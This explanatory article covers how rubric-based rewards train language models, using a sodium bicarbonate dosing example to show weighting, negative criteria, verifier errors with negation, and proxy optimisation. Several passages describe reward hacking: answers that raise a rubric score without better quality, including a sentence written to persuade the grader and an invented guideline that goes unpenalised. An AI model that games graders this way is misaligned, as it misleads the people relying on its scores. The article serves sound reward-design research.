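# Failure modes and negative criteria in rubric-based rewards for reinforcement learning

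## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice or explaining a scientific result. For each training question, an expert or another language model writes a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, a term from educational measurement. A second model then checks the answers of the model in training against the rubric, and the result becomes the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check on its own.

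In reinforcement learning, roughly, a model tries something and receives a number, and training makes whatever earned a high number more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, the general term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so the policy in effect produces answers to prompts, and usually gives different answers even to the same prompt.

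### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution. In programming, it can run the code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works well in both subjects. It does not work for a question like how to treat a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. Good replies differ in wording, order and detail, and a bad reply may have the right dose but the wrong reasoning, or the reverse, so a program cannot tell good replies from bad ones by comparing text.

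Before rubrics, developers had two main substitutes for exact checking. One is a reward model, a network that learns from many human choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to learn superficial features like length and formatting. The other is to ask a strong language model for a mark out of ten, which is cheap but combines accuracy, completeness and safety into one number with no stated basis. A rubric splits the judgment into smaller yes-or-no questions. Exact checking is then the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, which an answer meets if it matches the known solution.

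Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, already used written rules to train a model. It applied one fixed set of principles to all tasks, whereas the newer rubrics are usually written for a single prompt.

### One training step

For example, one prompt in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues describes a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies the base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by body weight and 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks.

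The policy first writes several answers to this prompt. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The verifier, the language model that checks answers during training, then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In the version of this task that *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prints in full, the verifier receives the conversation and a numbered list of criteria, and returns "true" or "false" for each number, with no explanation.

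Each criterion has a weight, a number that expresses how much it matters. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights through four labels. An Essential criterion covers a critical fact or a safety check, and an answer that misses it is invalid. Important criteria concern key reasoning or completeness, and Optional ones helpful style or extra depth. A Pitfall describes a mistake or omission that people often make on that particular prompt. In training the labels stood for weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The basic reward is then a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that prompts with long and short rubrics remain comparable:

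reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the verifier finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The table applies this formula to four hypothetical answers to the bicarbonate question, using shortened versions of its seven criteria. Answer D does the arithmetic and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning.

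| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula (Essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (Essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first (Important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose (Important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
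| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (Important) | 0.7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit (Optional) | 0.3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Avoids giving the full dose with no word on overcorrection (Pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Weight earned, out of 5.3** | | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The last criterion in the list is a negative criterion, which covers something an answer should not do. Its weight is positive because Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively for training, so an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. Other designs describe the bad behaviour itself and give it a negative weight. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, allows integer weights from −10 to 10, and one of its negative criteria applies when an answer discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code.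 Designs also differ in how they count negative points in the total.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This did somewhat better overall than the explicit sum over criteria, but a single score doesn't show which criteria an answer met or failed.

### From rewards to an update

The four rewards now have to change the policy. Gunjal and colleagues did this with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group, meaning all the answers sampled for the same prompt, as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is its distance from that average in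 units of the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the example, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the advantages are +1.3 for A, +0.6 for B, −0.7 for C and −1.2 for D. The update raises the probability of the tokens in A and B and lowers that of the tokens in C and D. To keep each step small, the algorithm caps how much it rewards a change in any token's probability and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 such steps.

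An answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Answer D has a negative advantage because the other three answers scored higher. In a group of weaker answers, the same 0.38 could be the highest reward, and the policy would move towards recommending 780 mEq. If all the sampled answers share a fault, it lowers every reward equally, and subtracting the mean cancels the penalty. A criterion against that fault therefore has no effect on the policy until at least one answer in the group avoids it.

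*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also inflates advantages on questions where the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With rubrics, this can inflate trivial differences. Suppose four answers agree on everything except the Optional criterion about the base deficit, and one of them meets it. Its reward is higher by 0.06, and its advantage is +1.7. Its advantage would also be +1.7 if the only difference were that it alone recommended the safe dose. The weights determine which answer scores higher when criteria favor different answers, but they do not affect the size of the policy update when a single criterion separates the group.

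If all the answers to a prompt get the same rubric score, the model learns nothing from the rubric. Wang and colleagues sampled a group of eight answers per prompt and found that after 600 steps of one run, every answer had full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups.

In its standard form for a reward that arrives at the end, GRPO also gives every token the advantage of the whole answer. The verifier may have made seven separate decisions about answer A, but training combines them into one reward, so the best and worst sentences in A both get an advantage of +1.3.

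### Where the criteria come from

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini write them for about as many science prompts, giving both models a reference answer for each prompt. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and wrote 7.5 on average. Pitfall criteria made up 13.1% of the items in the medical set and 14.5% in the science set. With the weights used in training, they accounted for slightly more of the total available reward across all prompts, about 16% and 18%. However, in a test on another set of prompts, the trained policy scored the same without them.

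These rubrics worked better as a training signal than a bare mark out of ten. The best variant improved on it by up to 31%, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the final answers, so the policy could have gained by learning that judge's habits. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a known right option. Gunjal and colleagues also trained on part of HealthBench itself and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it. Training with the bare mark led to a score of 23.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer and 35.9% when it used a rubric written from reference answers. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether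 through a reference answer or a rubric.

HealthBench is the other main source of criteria in this field. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2025 to test how models handle 5,000 realistic health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) describes each case as a conversation ending with a user's message, plus a set of criteria. Each criterion has a text, a number of points and one of five capability axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The points range from −10 to 10. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

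Gunjal and colleagues report 48,000 criteria in the benchmark. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 57,237, including repeats. Of these, 49,184 each apply to only one conversation. The other 8,053 are uses of just 34 general criteria, which the benchmark attaches to a conversation when at least two thirds of the clinicians consulted find them relevant.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to audit the AI summaries in Google's search results. The 3,474 English-language questions with a usable summary, which make up most of the benchmark, had 41,180 criteria. Of these, 12,218, or about 30%, described content to avoid, roughly twice the share of pitfalls in the model-written rubrics. Not all of these negative criteria guard against false or harmful statements, because some penalise an omission. One that Wang and colleagues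 reproduce takes 5 points from an answer about neck pain that fails to say which worsening symptoms call for professional help.

OpenAI built HealthBench for testing, but researchers have since trained on it too. Wang and colleagues used 4,500 of its conversations for training and kept 500 for evaluation. The benchmark's standard grader is GPT-4.1, whose grading OpenAI compared with that of physicians. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated that check on 3,000 cases that physicians had marked, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). That result applies only to GPT-4.1, while Wang and colleagues took their training verdicts from another model, Qwen3-32B. A verifier used in training can be much less accurate.

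### A stand-in for quality

The weighted rubric score is a proxy reward, a number that a computer can calculate in place of the answer's quality, which it cannot measure directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use "reward hacking" in its standard sense: the policy increases the reward while moving away from the quality that the reward was meant to capture. This does not require any intention to cheat, and in ordinary rubric-based training the policy does not even see the rubric. It produces varied answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above their group's average, whether or not the higher score reflects better quality.

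The verifier can cause such a gap by misreading an answer, but the gap can also arise when the verifier makes no mistake. Suppose answer A, with its perfect score, ends by citing a treatment guideline that does not exist. None of the seven criteria concerns citations, so all seven verdicts remain correct, the reward remains 1.00, and the sentence with the invented guideline receives the same +1.3 as the sentence with the safe dose. Farrow and colleagues give a starker example from medicine, in which a safe instruction and a version with a hundredfold dosing error received practically the same score from the same rubric and grader. A physician who writes a dozen criteria for a conversation can foresee only some of the ways an answer might go wrong.

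## Ways to write a failure into a rubric

A rubric writer who foresees a mistake still has to describe it in a criterion that a verifier can answer with yes or no. The wording affects which answers lose credit, and some wordings lead a language model to the opposite of the verdict the writer wanted. The bicarbonate question is a convenient test case because its main danger is a single number, the 780 mEq that answer D recommends in the earlier table.

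### One overdose in five forms

The table shows five hypothetical criteria written with D's mistake in mind, each worth 8 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Form | Criterion | Correct verdict on D | Points for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty criterion | Recommends giving 780 mEq in the first four hours (−8) | met | −8 |
| Avoidance criterion | Does not recommend giving 780 mEq in the first four hours (+8) | not met | 0 |
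| Limit inside a positive criterion | Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, without offering 780 mEq as an alternative (+8) | not met | 0 |
| Catch-all | Contains no false or unsafe statement (+8) | not met | 0 |
| Criterion against text addressed to the grader | Asserts that the answer is safe or complete, in place of showing it (−8) | not met | 0 |

A penalty criterion describes the bad behaviour itself. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 expert-written criteria, some of them penalties. In one question, a friend repeatedly transferred money to the defendant, then sued to recover it as loans. An answer loses 6 points if it advises the defendant to admit the money was a loan in return for lower interest or payment by instalments.

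A penalty can add information even where a positive criterion covers the same point. In a LexRubric question about three creditors with claims on one car, an answer earns 10 points for the correct order of priority, and a negative criterion penalizes the reversed order. Together, the two criteria distinguish answers that give the right order, the wrong order or no order. For the bicarbonate patient, +8 for 150 mEq and −8 for 780 mEq would likewise score an answer that recommends an overdose below one that names no dose. But penalties are narrow. A verifier that checks for the number 780 may not penalize an answer that recommends 700 mEq or "the full calculated amount".

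An avoidance criterion awards points when the fault is absent, instead of deducting them when it is present. If f is 1 when the answer contains the fault and 0 when it does not, the penalty adds −8f to the score and the avoidance criterion adds 8 − 8f. The two differ by a constant, which cancels out when GRPO compares the answers in a group. With an accurate verifier, both forms therefore train the policy in the same way, unless the scoring rule cuts off scores below zero. The scores differ, however. An answer that only advises calling a doctor earns all 8 points for avoiding the overdose, so a rubric with many avoidance criteria gives evasive answers a high score. The avoidance criterion also contains a negation, which verifiers sometimes misread.

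Putting a limit inside a positive criterion prevents an answer from earning the points by naming both doses as a hedge. In a question about counterfeit cigarettes, Chen and colleagues give 7 points for a clear conclusion that neither of two men committed a particular trademark offence, and specify that a conditional conclusion does not count. But the verifier then has to combine two judgments in one verdict, which makes different failures indistinguishable. An answer that names no dose and an answer that recommends 780 mEq both get 0, so this criterion gives the policy no incentive to omit the dose rather than recommend an overdose.

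A catch-all criterion covers a whole class of mistakes without naming any. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria for all prompts, the first of which required correct information "without factual errors, inaccuracies, or hallucinations that could mislead the user". The resulting policy did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the requirements and typical failures that a generic list misses, but the comparison replaced the whole rubric, so it does not isolate the effect of the catch-all. In Answer D, the arithmetic is correct and 780 mEq is what the usual formula gives, so a verifier with only a catch-all has to recognize without guidance that giving the whole amount at once is dangerous. A specific criterion would state that danger, but a catch-all can also catch mistakes that nobody predicted.

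The last form concerns sentences written for the grader instead of the user. Suppose D ended with the words "This answer recommends a safe partial dose and explains the risk of overcorrection." A careless verifier might accept the sentence as proof and mark both the dose and the explanation as met. While training models at Surge AI, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) watched for a similar problem, answers that satisfy a criterion in wording but not in substance. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, they report inspecting a sample of answers from before and after training and finding no systematic loss of quality.

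The same criterion against such text can be used for every prompt. However, the verifier that was misled by the sentence has to judge this criterion too, and may be misled again. The criterion can also penalize a harmless summary ("In short, give 150 mEq"), so its wording has to target claims about the answer's own quality. It doesn't penalize the overdose in D, because D makes no such claim.

### What makes a failure checkable

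The verifier is given only the conversation, the answer and the criterion, so the failure has to be visible there. A criterion should describe something the answer states, such as "gives 780 mEq as the dose to administer", rather than guess at the reason behind it, such as "misunderstands acid–base balance". Other failures are in the text but take outside information to recognise. For instance, a verifier that cannot search cannot tell an invented guideline from a real one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rules out criteria that need an external search and puts the necessary facts into the criterion. For example, a criterion about the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics should list their names.

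The same guidelines give "the response must be accurate" as an example of a vague criterion. "Recommends a dangerously high dose" is nearly as vague, because the verifier has to choose the threshold. A physician can set that threshold by writing a maximum number of mEq into the criterion, which would also catch the 700 mEq dose that was missed. Vagueness may be one reason Gunjal and colleagues saw no benefit from their model-written pitfalls. They suggest that writing effective pitfalls requires anticipating the policy's most common or critical mistakes, which often takes human expertise.

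In LexRubric, Chen and colleagues require that a judge be able to assess each criterion from the answer alone, without consulting another criterion or document. "Gives no warning about this dose" fails that test because "this dose" refers to another criterion. Each criterion must also cover a single requirement and be judged as either met or not met.

When the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, GRPO magnifies that difference. A penalty for a missing space between a number and its unit could then drive an update as strongly as a penalty for an overdose, which is a reason to leave trivial faults out. The weight of a penalty should also match the severity of the failure. In the rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print for the bicarbonate question, the pitfall has a weight of −1 and the formula a weight of 5, so an answer gains far more from the arithmetic than it loses by omitting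 the warning. Their training weights are much closer, at 0.9 for the pitfall and 1.0 for the formula. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, sorts failures by severity. Of its 1,726 criteria for open-ended consultations, 657 are negative, and it deducts two points for a major error and one for a minor error.

Splitting criteria into single requirements can go too far. Mehta and colleagues argue that applying this rule literally weakens the training signal, so they aim for the "smallest meaningful unit" instead. Suppose a rubric splits an 8-point criterion for recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours into four 2-point criteria: the answer recommends sodium bicarbonate, states a dose in mEq, refers to the first four hours, and gives a figure of about 150. Answer D would earn nothing from the original criterion but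 can earn 6 of the 8 points after the split. Mehta and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning, such partial credit can favour answers that are confidently wrong but superficially similar to correct ones.

They also advise rubric authors to write from the user's intent. In their example, a user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric author who took the request literally would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Their rubric authors read several model answers before writing any criteria, and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. A rubric author could make the same mistake with the bicarbonate question, which is how much to give in the first four hours "to correct his metabolic acidosis". By the formula, the amount that corrects it is 780 mEq. A rubric author who thinks about why someone would ask this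 will write criteria about what is safe to give.

No controlled experiment supports either piece of advice so far. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 900 prompts with rubrics of this kind, and the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. They did only one run and did not compare these rubrics with rubrics written another way. They also did not test penalties, since every criterion was a requirement that added to the score.

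Before using a criterion, the rubric's author tests it on the verifier. The author grades a reference answer by hand and compares the result with the verifier's verdict. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the verifier's verdict changes too. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed this test because the verifier flagged the words "his heart". Once the criterion defined alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, the verifier's verdicts matched the author's on both the original and the edited answer.

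### A weight with the wrong sign

Even a clear criterion rewards the wrong answers if its weight has the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues print two example rubrics, each with one pitfall weighted −1. The pitfall for the bicarbonate question begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes the fault. The other rubric is for a chemistry question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Its pitfall says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that solubility constants for ionic compounds determine the solubility of a covalent acid. This describes the correct behaviour, so the negative weight would penalise answers that meet the criterion.

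The training weight, however, is +0.9, and a footnote gives "The response avoids misinformation" as an example of the positive wording used with it. But the instructions to the model that wrote the medical rubrics require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which normally introduce a fault. The table shows the effect of each weight if the verifier reads the two printed items literally.

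| Printed item | Answer | Literal verdict | With weight −1 | With weight +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | Mentions them | not met | 0 | 0 |
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | Leaves them out | met | −1 | +0.9 |
| Must not make the false assumption about solubility | Avoids it | met | −1 | +0.9 |
| Must not make the false assumption about solubility | Makes it | not met | 0 | 0 |

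The bicarbonate item works as intended with a weight of −1, but a weight of +0.9 would reward answers for leaving out the warning. The chemistry item needs the positive weight because answers meet it by avoiding the mistake, and a weight of −1 would deduct a point from those answers.

Such a reversal can change which answers training reinforces. Suppose the verifier applied the printed bicarbonate pitfall with a weight of +0.9 to the four answers in the earlier table. A, B and C would each lose 0.9 points, and D would gain 0.9. D, which recommends the overdose, would then rank above C, which recommends the safe dose and explains why, because D's reward would rise from 0.38 to 0.55 and C's would fall from 0.49 to 0.32.

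The published results do not show that this happened. Gunjal and colleagues may have reworded the pitfalls before training, as the footnote suggests, and a judge that saw the label "Pitfall" could have inferred the item's purpose. In their best variant, the judge gave a single overall score instead of adding up weights.

The reward formula of Mehta and colleagues allows penalty-only criteria, which subtract points when an answer does not satisfy them. Such a criterion describes correct behaviour but can only lower the score. The chemistry item would work under this rule, unlike the bicarbonate item. Because conventions differ, anyone who combines rubrics from several sources should check the sign of each item, for instance by confirming that an answer with the fault receives a lower reward than one without it.

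Rewriting a criterion can also reverse its effect. If a positive criterion becomes stricter, fewer answers meet it, but if a penalty becomes stricter, more answers trigger it. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a language model to revise penalties and instructs it to consider only which answers trigger the penalty. A stronger penalty must be triggered by more answers, whether the criterion begins with "fails to" or describes the bad behaviour directly. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, use HealthBench rubrics as plain checklists, where passing an item should always be good. They therefore reword the negative criteria so that passing is good, and forbid double negatives.

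### Instructions for the verifier

With a penalty criterion, the verifier has to return "true" for a bad answer, and it can easily confuse this with a verdict on the answer's quality. HealthBench-style prompts include a warning about this. The version in *RubricHub* (2026) tells the judge to return whether the answer meets the criterion, "and not whether the response is good or not". In one example, a user asks if smoking is good for them, the assistant answers that it is bad, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct output is false, because the information was accurate. The correct output is also false in a second example, which applies the criterion "Is overly verbose" to a concise answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions for its reference judge.

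Chen and colleagues' LexRubric prompt has similar examples, followed by a long explanation of negative criteria. According to the explanation, a negative criterion may mention what a good answer would contain, but only to explain the fault, and the judge should check only whether the fault is present. The end of the prompt indicates whether the current item is a negative criterion.

This prompt also requires the judge to return false if the relevant passage is too general or if a match would take several steps of inference. In doubtful cases, the answer therefore gets no credit on positive criteria and no deduction on negative ones, which makes the rubric harsh on omissions and lenient on faults. Wang and colleagues add a requirement in NPCBench that the judge point to the offending content before marking a negative criterion as true. Omissions have a separate rule because there is no content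 to point to.

### How verifiers read negation

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether the form of a criterion changes the verdict when its meaning stays the same. They wrote 12 criteria for counsellors in support conversations, each in four versions. The plain version of one criterion requires the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negated version has the same meaning but says that the counsellor "does not finish the counselor's final turn without summarizing". The other two versions, which also have the same meaning as each other, make an exception for clients who have said they need no summary. One begins with an "if" clause, and the other adds the exception at the end.

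Each version existed in Korean and in English. Six inexpensive models from three providers judged 144 short constructed cases and 60 dialogues translated into Korean from an existing collection. Each verdict was "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

A model gave different verdicts to the plain and negated versions of a criterion in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean. For the "if" and exception versions, the rates were 11.0% and 14.9%. The test needs no human labels, because when two criteria mean the same thing but get different verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong. A 12.1% rate of differing verdicts therefore implies that at least 6% of the verdicts are wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the test misses cases where the model is wrong both times.

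The models differed widely in how often they flipped. On the constructed cases with Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flipped in 3.8% of the equivalent pairs and GPT-5.4 nano in 24.3%. With English criteria, rates ranged from 2.8% to 10.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Han and Kim ran with reasoning as a reference, never flipped between the plain and negated English versions of the constructed cases, although some of its verdicts were missing. Negation also made models disagree more with one another. Between providers, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, fell from 0.89 for plain English criteria to 0.78 for negated ones, and from 0.83 to 0.51 in Korean.

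In at least some of these errors, the model reversed the verdict. In one case the counsellor did summarise the conversation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "met" for the plain Korean criterion and for both English versions. For the negated Korean version it returned "violated", but correctly explained that the counsellor had summarised in the final turn, so someone who checked only the explanations would have missed the error. The summary criterion produced 25 flips that occurred in Korean but not in English, and in 23 of them the negated Korean version was the only one with a different verdict.

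The models still agree more when they explain their verdicts. When they returned only verdicts, kappa between providers fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with English criteria and from 0.64 to 0.55 with Korean ones. Some training runs, including the one in *OPD Before RL*, use verdicts without explanations.

The negated criteria in this experiment are double negatives, so the flip rates may overstate the difficulty of a simple avoidance criterion like "does not recommend 780 mEq". The rates are more relevant to the pitfall in the earlier table, "avoids giving the full dose with no word on overcorrection", which has the same structure. Claude wrote all the criteria and constructed cases, and no human reviewed them before the experiment.

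In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when a criterion is reversed. They sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and used another model to reverse one criterion for each. Qwen2.5-7B then judged the same answer against each version. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with Llama's. In most pairs (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), the judge found that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so these figures show how badly a weak verifier can do.

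Bagaria and colleagues also found that words like "fail" and "not" appear more often in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. This alone is not evidence of error, because many HealthBench criteria with these words describe faults that a good answer should not have.

A verifier biased towards "not met" makes scores too high on penalty criteria, because some faults go unpenalized, and too low on avoidance criteria, because some answers without the fault get no credit for avoiding it.

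### Accuracy against human judgment

A consistent verifier can still be wrong, so its verdicts on negative criteria also need to be compared with people's. Published agreement figures often combine positive and negative criteria. In LexRubric, for example, the judge Qwen3.6-27B agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.589, but Chen and colleagues do not report agreement on negative criteria separately. A combined figure can hide a failure to detect faults. If 10 of 100 answers contain a certain fault, a verifier that never reports it is right 90% of the time.

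*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measures this more directly, because the judge decides whether an answer commits a described violation. Two people labelled each of 90 answers. They agreed with the judge in 86.7% of comparisons (a kappa of 0.71) and with each other in 88.9% (0.76). The sample is small, but it suggests that a capable model can recognise a clearly described fault about as reliably as people can.

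In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with human experts in 89% to 98% of cases where the experts found that an answer did not satisfy a criterion. The judges were stricter than the experts about marking criteria as satisfied, and the paper suggests that judges and experts interpret partial fulfilment differently. If judges are equally strict about marking a penalty as "met", answers with a partial or ambiguous fault will keep their points. This is an extrapolation, because the paper measured agreement on criteria in general.

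In NPCBench, Wang and colleagues compared model judges with physicians and found imbalances between the judges' sensitivity and specificity. For a negative criterion, sensitivity is the share of real faults that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of fault-free answers that it clears. The benchmark's main judge flagged a major error in 14.6% of the answers from GPT-5.1, the model with the highest consultation score. Low sensitivity would make that figure too low, and low specificity would make it too high.

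## What happens to qualities that no criterion measures

Even with an accurate verifier, training can degrade a quality, such as brevity, that no criterion mentions. Economists studied the same problem in workers' pay long before language models existed. Their results help predict when an unmeasured quality will get worse.

### Pay for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for scores makes teachers spend more time on basic skills, some of it taken from the rest of their teaching.

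The best size for the bonus depends on how the tasks interact. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefit to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task's own cost rises. If the worker does not mind risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is:

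bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

When the tasks compete for time, which economists call being substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be lower than B₁, the right rate for a job with only the measured task. When work on one task makes the other easier, the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be higher than B₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in an extreme case the best bonus is zero. Suppose a home renovation is worthless without care and attention to detail, which the owner cannot measure, while finishing on time is easy to measure. The owner should then pay a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. The proof assumes that contractors do some careful work without a bonus, just as a language model has some accuracy and relevance from earlier training before rubric training begins.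 The counterpart of a fixed wage is an equal reward for every answer, which under GRPO gives the policy no learning signal.

A less drastic option is to reward the measured task less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this to self-driving cars. Speed is easy to reward but consideration for other drivers is not, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. Similarly, a rubric author who cannot write a workable criterion for accuracy could still protect accuracy by lowering the weights of competing criteria.

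### When a proxy leaves attributes out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much harm a machine does when it optimizes an incomplete goal without limit. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's reward, called the proxy, depends on only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

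One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose, as an illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total value starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1.

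Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy by trading some of that attribute for more of a rewarded one. They also prove that total value to the person eventually falls below any chosen level if at least one unrewarded attribute can fall far enough and a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition, because each further gain in revenue is eventually worth less than the well-being given up for it.

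One of two proposed remedies is to stop the machine from changing attributes outside the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The nearest equivalent in GRPO is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which restrains good and bad changes alike. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this penalty in medical training and found that it restored answer quality only at a strength that stopped the policy from learning.

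The other remedy is to regularly revise the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most, such as well-being once it has become scarce. Improvement is certain only if the machine makes changes slowly between revisions and, whenever it lowers one attribute, uses the freed resources for another. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

### Ignored or traded away

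Only some of these assumptions fit written answers. Rubrics leave out attributes, and a reader's attention is limited. But the reward has a maximum, because each yes-or-no criterion adds points only once, and training usually stops well before the policy reaches that maximum. Most importantly, the qualities of a text do not all draw on one resource. A true sentence need not be longer than a false one, and the reasoning that makes an answer accurate can also make it coherent.

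Training may have no consistent effect on a quality that no criterion covers. If answers with invented citations score no better on average than answers without them, GRPO does not consistently make such citations more or less common. But training reduces an unmeasured quality when the text that raises the score also harms that quality. Conciseness is the clearest example, since each sentence added to meet a criterion makes the answer longer.

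A training step changes the average level of a quality roughly in proportion to the quality's covariance with the reward across the policy's answers. A quality that no criterion measures therefore improves if this covariance is positive, declines if it is negative, and stays about the same if it is zero. Researchers could estimate the covariance before training by rating a sample of the policy's answers on the quality and comparing the ratings with the rubric scores.

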